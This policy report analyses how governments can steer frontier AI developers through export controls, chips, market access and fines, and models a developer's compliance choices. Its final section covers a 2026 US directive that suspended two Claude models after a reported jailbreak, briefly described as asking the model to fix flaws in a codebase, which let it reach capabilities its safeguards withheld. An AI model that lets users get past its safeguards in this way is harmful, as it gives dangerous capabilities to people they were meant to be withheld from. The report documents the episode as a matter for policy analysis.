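# Which policy levers can steer frontier AI developers under international competition

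## Who are the frontier AI developers, and what do they need from governments?

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Perhaps a dozen firms fit that description. Nearly all are headquartered in the United States or China, and most have customers in many other countries. Governments want the income and the military and scientific advantages that these models bring, but they also worry about what the models can do. Anthropic, one of the developers, warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms, as The Paypers reported in *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

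A policy lever is a tool a government can use to change a developer's conduct, whether by order, price, permission or bargain. By this definition, a new law is a lever only if it changes how at least one developer acts.

A government may care about six kinds of conduct by a developer. The first is training, which covers what the firm trains and whether it stops when something goes wrong. The second is how well the firm secures its systems, above all the trained parameters, which a thief could copy. The third is testing, both which tests the firm runs and who sees the results. The fourth is internal deployment, the firm's own use of a model, which can begin long before a public release or go on without one. The fifth is what the firm releases, to whom, and in what form. The sixth is the country where the firm does all this.

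Release is the most visible of the six, but it uses a minor share of the computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimated that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. A rule that covers only the finished product misses most of that activity, unless the government also bases permission to sell on how the firm trained and tested the model.

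### Where the developers are

Five American firms belong on the list. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are based in San Francisco. Google (Mountain View) and Meta (Menlo Park) build frontier models alongside their advertising businesses. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, and ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi in Beijing. Europe's one candidate is Mistral AI in Paris. Its models have trailed the American and Chinese leaders, so whether it counts depends on how near the frontier a developer must be. Mistral and most of the Chinese firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back after release.

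A developer's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. A host government is that of any other country where the developer sells, builds or hires. The distinction is not always clear. Google's home government is that of the United States, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London, which makes Britain an unusually important host.

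### From lithography machines to customers

Outsiders can document Anthropic's needs better than any other developer's, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Korea Times, in *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), called it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. That is true only if one excludes firms like Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, whose shares have traded for years.

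All of these firms depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the memory that sits beside the processor. American firms do most of the chip design. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). All four rely on TSMC, so using several designers does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Taiwan. Anthropic told investors that the concentration of advanced manufacturing there exposes it to tensions with China.

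A stage like this is called a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that their governments can block everyone further along the chain. The United States acts on the chain mainly through export controls, which are rules that forbid transferring goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons, or require a license to do so. Chinese developers therefore need either American permission or chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose manufacturers lack ASML's best machines.

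Chips need buildings and electricity, which cost very large sums. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its commitments to its largest partners are at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, all payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 2026). Some contracts are more flexible, such as a SpaceX lease that Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*).

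The country where a data centre is built controls the land, building permits and grid connection, often together with a province or town. This may give countries with plentiful electricity leverage over developers, but data centres abroad still need chips, which are subject to American export controls. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted by IANS, that these controls "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers". A host government with spare electricity may therefore also have to negotiate with the US government.

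The workforce is small by comparison. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Most developers recruit internationally, so visas matter. Anthropic named "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among the ways a government could act against it. Some of the jobs also go to other countries. In 2025 Anthropic planned more than 100 new positions across Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

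#### Capital and revenue

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion before its listing and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share sale brought in another $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private placement. The Korea Times lists the buyers in that placement as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All but TSMC are American, and each makes chips, designs them or rents them out.

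Investors gained little say over Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial interest elects a majority of the board. The holders of the non-voting shares are mostly business partners. A foreign government could not steer the firm by buying shares in it. A securities regulator has more influence because it can require disclosure as a condition of access to public investors. According to a Hindustan Times headline, the filing revealed a month-long pause in training and security failures involving four models.

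Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. These figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, but OpenAI never filed it with a regulator. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs that year went to Microsoft.

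The only figures for 2026 are secondhand. One unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, with $70 billion expected by the end of the year. The Paypers, which relayed the report, noted that OpenAI declined to comment.

#### Customers and permission

The more a foreign market is worth to a developer, the more leverage a government gains by threatening to close it. The best evidence of what these markets are worth comes from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Reuters saw a copy and reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's sales in 2025, which leaves a little over $1.5 billion for all other countries combined. Revenue has grown so fast since then that the US share may well have changed.

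In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, Reuters reported. The foreign share of revenue is probably different because consumers bring in a minor part of the money. Subscriptions came to $789 million in 2025, against about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by the amount they use. A host government that counts users would therefore overestimate how much revenue the firm would lose if it were shut out.

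Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell it to their own cloud customers. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. All three resellers are American, so Washington could reach almost half of Anthropic's sales through them as well as through Anthropic itself. Anthropic is also exposed because its sales are concentrated. Five customers, whom it did not name, supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to Muppidi and Hirsch.

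Finally, a developer needs legal permission to operate. Its home government can license, inspect or stop almost anything it does. A host government mostly controls market access, the permission to sell in its country, and can attach conditions to it. On a smaller scale, governments also control whether a developer can raise money in their countries. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered its shares to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe. It needed to satisfy the rules in each place.

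| Need | Countries that control it | Matching instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Netherlands (lithography), Taiwan (manufacture), South Korea (memory), United States (design, and export licences); China for its own less advanced chips | Export controls, factory subsidies |
| Data centres and electricity | The country where the site stands; the United States too, if the site needs American chips | Building permits, grid connections, land, public money |
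| Skilled staff | United States and China; Britain, Ireland, Switzerland and Japan as hosts of offices | Visas, travel limits, labour law |
| Capital | Mainly the United States; China for its own developers | Disclosure rules, investment screening, state funds |
| Customers | United States first; then the EU, Britain, Japan and other rich markets; China for its own developers | Market access, government contracts |
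| Legal permission | Home government for the whole firm; host governments for activity on their territory | Testing and reporting duties, licences, fines, orders to stop |

Several of these instruments work by conditionality, which means the government attaches duties to something it gives, such as a contract, money, land or electricity. The United States is named in every row but the last, where it has the home government's powers over American developers. China controls most of what its own developers need, with the large exception of advanced chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have jurisdiction over supply-chain stages that every leading developer depends on, although neither country has a frontier developer of its own. A country that uses such power hurts itself more the greater its openness, which is the degree to which its economy depends on foreign trade, investment and technology.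 For example, Taiwan could hardly cut off American chip designers without wrecking its main export business.

### Competition between firms and between states

Developers compete with one another for customers, researchers and chips. States, chiefly the United States and China, also compete, and they treat their developers partly as a means to military and economic strength. Competition between developers and competition between states call for different remedies.

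thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use its models to help build the next ones. Where those rivals are American, Washington could address this concern by imposing the same duty on all of them. No government has the authority to do this for both American and Chinese firms, and Washington and Beijing each have a reason to be lenient with firms whose success they count as their own.

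### Earlier classifications of policy levers

Before the AI industry reached its present scale, *AI Policy Levers*, a review by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ranked ten American policy instruments by how likely the US government was to use each for national security. Federal research spending came first, followed by restrictions on foreign investment and export controls. Two kinds of visa policy, secrecy orders and the screening of research before publication came next. The last three were the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the president direct private industry), antitrust, and the "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain information as classified from the moment it is created.

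Later events only partly matched the ranking. Export controls did become central, but in 2023 the Biden administration also used the Defense Production Act, eighth on the list, to require developers to report on their largest training runs. The list of ten omits government purchasing and electricity, and the review considers only what the American government might do.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described a broader set of levers in 2023. It listed nine direct levers, including controls, funding, immigration, infrastructure, procurement and regulation, and six enabling levers, such as international coalitions and intelligence, which make the direct ones work better. It then matched each direct lever to three goals: driving innovation, impeding adversaries and promoting safe deployment. It matched funding only to innovation, which leaves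 little room for funding a developer on condition that it secures its models. CSET noted that strict rules may push work to more lenient countries and that export controls usually need allies, but it treated these as tensions between goals and did not ask which levers they weaken most.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, offers a newer scheme with only two levers: direct state control, and influence over how concentrated private power is. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported or advised the project, which is relevant because the second lever concerns the power of large firms. CERRE counts control as real only where a state is both willing and able to exercise it. That ability, called state capacity, includes finding out what firms do, judging it and enforcing decisions. CERRE also argues that a few large firms are easier to monitor than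 many small ones but can more easily capture the state.

CERRE uses only two axes, which are enough to compare China with the EU but not to distinguish an export licence from a testing duty. GovAI and CSET distinguish between the instruments but sort them by what a government wants. Developers' possible responses, such as moving a data centre, withholding a product from one country or selling to someone else, have almost no effect on either classification.

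## When does a developer obey a national rule?

A developer that dislikes a rule can obey it, find a way around it or stop serving the country that made it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this choice as a game in which governments and firms each act with the other's likely response in mind. The paper starts with one country acting alone, then considers several countries competing.

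### One country acting alone

The game starts when a government decides whether to regulate a technology on its own territory. Most governments regulate at home first because their agencies, staff and police are there, and because enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

The firm then complies or evades. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first country. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. The cost of evading depends mostly on what the firm sells. A government can stop a car at the port or seize a factory, whereas a website can serve customers from almost anywhere. Google, for instance, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use exception. Europeans could use the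 service, but Google avoided liability under European copyright law because the copying took place outside the EU.

Frontier developers are only partly tied to the countries they operate in. Their data centres are huge and hard to move, so a country that hosts one has strong control over what happens inside it. But a trained model is a file that the developer can run in one country to serve customers in another, so a country that has only customers has much less to seize.

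When a developer avoids a national rule by moving work abroad, the government either tolerates this or extends its law beyond its borders. American and European competition authorities extended theirs when they began to prosecute cartels for raising domestic prices, wherever the members had made their deal. Congress did the same in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after an appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. The EU's AI Act was written from the start to cover providers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market. A developer may still gain by training outside the EU, because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done elsewhere. There may be other gaps.

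Finally, the firm decides whether to stay. Google and Meta left China because they did not want to meet some of the government's requirements.

The game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or expects the policing of evasion to cost more than it is worth.
- Firms comply and adapt their products to the country.
- Some firms comply while others evade, and the government puts up with it.
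- Firms withdraw from the market.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, even among sellers of digital goods, partly because firms expect governments to extend their laws in response. If they are right, a government's reputation for pursuing firms abroad affects how firms behave, even when the government seldom has to pursue them.

### Several countries competing

Competition between countries also lets firms share the gains from moving with the country that receives them. Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation. The firms brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland a reason to ease taxes and rules further while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own. In *Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) argues that capitalism drives the major AI companies to experiment on vulnerable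 people in countries with permissive rules, and concludes that relying on domestic regulation alone is shortsighted.

Governments can react by extending their laws abroad or by closing their markets to favour local industry. When many do so at once, a firm must learn many sets of rules, build separate versions of its product and give up some of the benefits of having all its users on one service. Lancieri and colleagues count all three as lost economies of scale. The outcome depends on how far governments disagree and how much firms gain from scale.

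| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments accept some arbitrage, and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Separate rules cost a lot, and governments can bridge their differences | Merger review |
| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Firms apply one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments do not force them back | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
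| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Content moderation |

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among countries with shared interests, because governments see AI as a matter of national security and will accept worse models in exchange for an advantage over rivals. In a shorter summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that Executive Order 14179, with which President Trump rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures in January 2025, may invite companies to move operations to the United States. Most of the leading developers were already there, so the order probably did more to lighten regulation for them than to attract new companies.

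The size of Anthropic's computing contracts suggests that developers still regard computing capacity as scarce, although Lancieri and colleagues expected the chip shortage to ease and good training data to become the tighter limit. Governments that control chips or electricity therefore have more leverage, relative to those that control data, than their article implies.

An article in ProMarket argues that divergent AI rules can also drive firms out of entire markets, and that small firms suffer most. A frontier developer can spread its legal costs over far more revenue, so for it the main cost of a rule is more likely to come from delaying a release or having to train a second model.

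### A simple calculation

Lancieri and colleagues do not quantify these choices. The arithmetic below is this report's simplification of their game, and its figures are assumptions.

Let M be a developer's profit from a product in the regulating country, C the cost of complying with the rule, p the chance that the government punishes a violation, and F the penalty. Evading the rule means selling the product there without complying, including by simply breaking the law.

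| Choice | Result for the developer |
|---|---|
| Comply | M − C |
| Evade | M − pF |
| Leave | 0 |

The developer loses C if it complies, pF on average if it evades, and M if it leaves, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine, and M is the value of the country's market. It therefore complies only when C is smaller than both pF and M. A government can fail to get the developer to comply because punishment is too unlikely or too light, or because its market is worth too little, which a higher fine would not change.

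Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $60 billion and faces a fine of 3 percent of it, the EU AI Act's ceiling for most violations by providers of general-purpose models. The fine, F, is then $1.8 billion. The developer has a new model that will earn $10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the regulating country. The rule requires outside testing, which takes six weeks.

Holding the model back for six weeks costs the developer 6/52 of $10 billion, or about $1.15 billion, if the delay is worldwide, and about $0.23 billion if it applies only in the regulating country. Obeying costs less than evading when the chance of punishment, p, exceeds the loss divided by the fine. The developer therefore accepts a worldwide delay only if p exceeds 0.64, and a local delay if p exceeds 0.13. A government that punishes one violation in four would get only the local delay.

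A p of 0.64 is hard to reach because the government has to notice the violation, prove it, decide to punish it and enforce the penalty. If each step succeeds four times in five, p is only 0.41. A heavier penalty can make up for a low p. If the government also bans the model for a year, the developer loses another $2 billion, F rises to $3.8 billion, and a worldwide delay becomes the cheaper choice once p exceeds 0.30. But a ban also takes the model away from the country's own users, which makes the threat less credible.

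The developer would not leave the country in this example, because withholding the model there for a year would cost $2 billion, more than even the worldwide delay. But six weeks are 11.5 percent of a year, so if a country supplies less than 11.5 percent of the model's earnings, the developer would lose less by skipping that country for the year than by delaying worldwide for six weeks. No fine, however large, could get that country a six-week worldwide delay. A local delay avoids this problem because it costs the developer only a fraction of what it earns there.

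The example assumes that the developer loses six weeks of sales for good. If half of the customers wait instead, both thresholds fall by half, to 0.32 and 0.06. How many wait depends on the competition. A customer who can switch to a rival's model may never come back, so the same six weeks of testing costs a developer less when the rule delays every rival equally.

### When one country's rule spreads

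The developer in the example would rather delay in one country than in all of them. But firms sometimes find it cheaper to follow one large market's strict rule everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU shapes global markets in this way without other governments' cooperation. Bradford calls the effect de facto when firms change their products and de jure when foreign governments copy EU law. Copied laws also affect developers by leaving them fewer places with weaker rules.

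ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the copying of EU rules regulatory imperialism and argues that it limits technology adoption in poorer countries and burdens their firms.

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions that must all hold for the Brussels effect to occur: a large market, the capacity to regulate, the political will to write strict rules, a target that cannot easily move, and a product that firms cannot cheaply divide into regional versions.

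#### A large market

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimate in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. They base this on the EU's share of world output (15 percent), Europe's share of AI spending (about 20 percent) and an estimate from the software market (22 percent). In the calculation above, a developer with a 15 percent EU share could delay a model worldwide for just under eight weeks before it became cheaper to withhold the model from the EU for a year. The EU's share of a frontier developer's earnings may well be lower. Anthropic, for example, made most of its 2025 sales in the United States.

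Siegmann and Anderljung add that the firms must sell across borders. EU rules on chemicals spread widely because the industry is global, while its rules on metals did not because most metal firms are regional. Frontier developers easily meet this condition.

#### Regulatory capacity

Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's capacity as high, but they warned that without enforcement firms could ignore its rules even inside the EU, and the rules would then not spread to other countries. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a mixed precedent. It changed products in several other countries, yet Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement. Experience with privacy also does not automatically carry over to frontier models, because a regulator needs people who can tell whether a developer's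 tests would have found a dangerous capability.

#### Political will

This condition has weakened. In 2024, an expert report for the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, criticised the GDPR and the AI Act as too complex. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that pressure from Washington and similar signals from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation.

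#### A target that cannot easily move

Bradford contrasts capital, which can go elsewhere when rules become burdensome, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. A developer can avoid a European rule on training AI models by training in another country, but it can't avoid a rule on selling them to Europeans without giving up those customers. Open-weight models give some customers a way around sales rules too. If regulation made commercial models worse or more expensive, they could download a foreign open-weight model and run it themselves.

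#### A product that firms cannot cheaply divide

Bradford says her theory relies most on the condition that a product is hard to divide between markets, and AI rules also differ most on this condition. The difficulty can be legal, technical or economic, and some firms keep a single standard to protect their reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a rule that forces a firm to change a basic feature early in development. To limit such a change to Europe, a developer would have to train and maintain two models. But it can add a filter or a label much later and switch it on in one region only.

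The release date is even easier to vary by country, because the developer can hold the model back from one market. According to Lancieri and colleagues, both Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Security is the hardest to vary, because a developer that protects its trained parameters from theft to satisfy the EU has protected the same file for everyone. Tests of the underlying model also largely apply across countries.

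A rule on release dates can also cost far more to obey than the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a PwC survey in which 68 percent of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with the GDPR. The worldwide delay in the example costs more than a hundred times the upper figure, so the GDPR's spread is weak evidence that a rule on release dates would spread too.

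These differences help explain why forecasts disagree. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some products that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as medical devices, and thought it possible for the general-purpose models on which others build. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared and before the EU settled the Act's text. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected only a limited Brussels effect. Crum doubts it because AI's risks, unlike the familiar ones that privacy law dealt with, are so uncertain that he expects governments to learn from one another instead of following one leader. He also points out that firms may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. For such firms, this benefit offsets part of C, and a rule may need very little enforcement.

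Duties to secure and test the underlying model are the most likely to spread beyond the EU, although they still depend on enforcement and political will. Rules about when and where a developer may sell the model will mostly stay local.

### What if the home government retaliates?

One objection to the calculation is that it includes only the developer and the regulator. A host government that fines an American firm may face tariffs or other reprisals from Washington, which M, C, p and F don't account for.

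The threat of US retaliation affects the developer's decision partly by lowering p, the chance that a violation leads to a fine. Suppose a host government has a 0.8 chance of finding and proving a violation, but only a 0.5 chance of going through with the fine once Washington objects. Then p is 0.4, which is below the 0.64 needed to obtain the worldwide delay but well above the 0.13 needed for the local one. The chance of going through with the fine would have to fall below about 0.16 before the developer ignored the local rule as well. On these figures, a much weaker threat is enough to defeat a rule that costs the developer a lot than one that costs it little.

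The objection reveals a weakness in the calculation, which treats the fine and the chance of punishment as independent. A larger fine gives the developer more reason to ask its home government for help, and gives that government more reason to step in. If doubling the fine halves the chance of punishment, the threat is no stronger. The best penalty may therefore be large enough to matter to the developer but too small to start a trade dispute.

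A home government can also punish the developer directly for obeying a foreign rule. If the developer loses H from that punishment, complying with the foreign rule yields M − C − H. The two governments may give contradictory orders, as when an American warrant under the CLOUD Act demands data that European privacy law restricts a firm from handing over. The developer then has to choose which government to disobey, and it will usually fear its home government more because most of its staff and assets are in that country.

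Crum's report about the Commission suggests that outside pressure can change a host's plans, but it does not separate Washington's influence from that of European companies. The host can also retaliate. Lancieri and colleagues include this tit-for-tat in their global game, where it pushes countries towards fragmentation.

### Why countries differ

M, C, p and F differ between governments. Comparative political economy, the study of how countries organise their firms, labour markets and states, can help explain why. Chauhan and Perera (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that anyone designing AI rules must consider how the preferences of workers and firms combine and which institutions constrain them. Their framework is mainly about how rules come about, but with state capacity and openness added, it can also be used to study whether developers will obey them.

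State capacity determines p, the chance of punishment. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) argues that democratic governments with market economies have limited influence over industry, a problem that state-capitalist China does not face. The paper is right that ownership and party control give Beijing extra means of pressure. But influence also depends on what a developer needs, and Chinese developers need advanced chips that Beijing cannot supply.

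A country's openness to foreign developers affects both M and how easily they can leave. A country that lets them sell freely can later threaten to take away their profits, while one that has already shut them out has no such leverage. Openness can also weaken the threat, because a country that relies on foreign models suffers when it loses them, and a developer that only sells there online can leave easily.

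A country's industry determines what the state can withhold from developers, such as chips, electricity or contracts, and how much the state hurts itself by enforcing a rule. If the developers are domestic, delaying them reduces the country's income and may lose it a lead over other countries. If its firms mainly use AI, enforcement puts their access to good models at risk. In *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation*, Jacobides, Gawer and colleagues (2025) likewise trace AI rules to domestic political economy and geopolitics, and they want governance that aligns the interests of suppliers and adopters.

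Workers shape the political demand for rules, and skilled staff can also refuse to do certain work. Chauhan and Perera note that AI, unlike earlier automation, affects higher-income workers in non-routine jobs. These workers may have more political influence than the factory workers replaced by earlier machines, although how they use it will depend on the country. Gingrich and Wu describe a core claim of comparative political economy, that institutions influence both how firms use a technology and how workers understand its risks. In one example, when a new technology took over workers' tasks, they moved to other tasks, kept their jobs and spoke well of the technology.

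Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* reports that elected works councils in Germany have a say over the use of AI in rules for hiring, transfers and dismissals, and that the employer must pay for an expert to advise them. In the United States, by contrast, *AI governance under the second Trump administration* (2026) reports that many proposals to strengthen workers' rights over AI have stalled. The German rights bind the employer that uses an AI system. They affect the system's developer only if enough employers refuse to buy products that would violate their agreements with workers.

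### Predictions for four types of country

The predictions below are the author's own and follow from the calculation and the four factors. The last column lists evidence that would count against each prediction.

| Type of country | What drives the developer's choice | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market economy with leading developers (United States) | Leaving would cost a developer most of its business, but firms are influential and organised labour is weak | The government has strong powers but rarely imposes lasting duties; it relies on bargains, contracts and export controls | A lasting duty to test or delay models that most developers opposed |
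| State-directed economy with developers (China) | Punishment is likely and leaving is difficult, but the state wants its firms to catch up | Quick obedience on matters of political control, and leniency where a rule would slow progress | A safety rule that holds back the leading Chinese models for months |
| Large, rich market with few developers and organised labour (EU) | The market is valuable and demand for rules is strong, but punishment is uncertain | Developers supply documents and tests and delay some releases locally; training sites and internal use change little | A developer moves its training or delays a release worldwide to satisfy the EU |
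| Small open economy without developers (New Zealand) | The market is worth little to a developer, and losing access would hurt local users | The government borrows a larger market's rules or bargains over local investment | A developer changes a model worldwide to satisfy one such country |

Siegmann and Anderljung note that New Zealand has already written the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, into its own regulation. If a small country does the same with a larger country's AI rule, a developer that ignores the rule would lose both markets.

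Smaller countries may need rules the most. Leicht argues in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World* that most middle powers (countries with some influence but well behind the United States and China) are more exposed to job losses from AI, have less regulatory leverage and cannot expect much tax revenue from it. If that is correct, voters there will demand action that their governments cannot force developers to take.

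The Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions because they control chokepoints in the chip supply. Their leverage does not depend on M, since a developer that gave up every customer in both countries would still need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. But cutting off supply would also hurt their own exporters, so either country would struggle to act alone over something as small as a six-week delay.

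## What can Washington make American developers do?

Five leading developers are based in the United States. In 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market for 18 days, slowed the release of a third, barred Anthropic from military supply chains and got six companies to promise outside audits. Officials did this without a new act of Congress, by using older laws on exports and purchasing or by asking companies to cooperate.

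### Early access by invitation

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Like other executive orders, it instructs federal agencies, and it places no duty on developers. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and several other agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

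The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

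Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This promise was weaker than it may have seemed to developers, because it limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini noted that the order sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer, and that a developer has little chance of contesting a decision based on classified tests. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* predicted that taking part could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a firm that refused would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. By contrast, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Mariana Olaizola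 Rosenblat as saying that the order "drew the right map" but stopped short by not making the framework binding.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, especially hacking, and offered a much smaller group Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic gave the government a preview before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

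Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day and kept its other models available.

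The legal basis was export control. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify one company at a time by letter, without writing a general rule. HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

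The directive restricted foreigners' access to the models, but Americans lost access too. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. To comply without one, however, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who used the models. Greenberg Traurig explains that this is hard because many people reach a model indirectly, through another company's software or through automated agents that send requests on their behalf.

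#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government acted after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. CNN's Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon and says the technique was supposed to give Fable the capabilities of Mythos. If so, anyone with a Fable subscription might have been able to use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell without restrictions. It is surprising that the report came from Amazon, since Amazon resells Claude.

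Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which works for a few tasks, from a universal one, which unlocks most of what the safeguards block. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that recalling models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

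The two sides disagreed partly about whether the test should be if a user can get past the safeguards at all, or if the user gains something that other public models do not already offer. Fable failed the first test, but Anthropic had a good case on the second, provided that its description of the demonstration was complete. Only someone who had seen Amazon's full report could check that.

#### How the controls ended

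In the week before 30 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order Trump had signed four weeks earlier disclaimed any licensing requirement.

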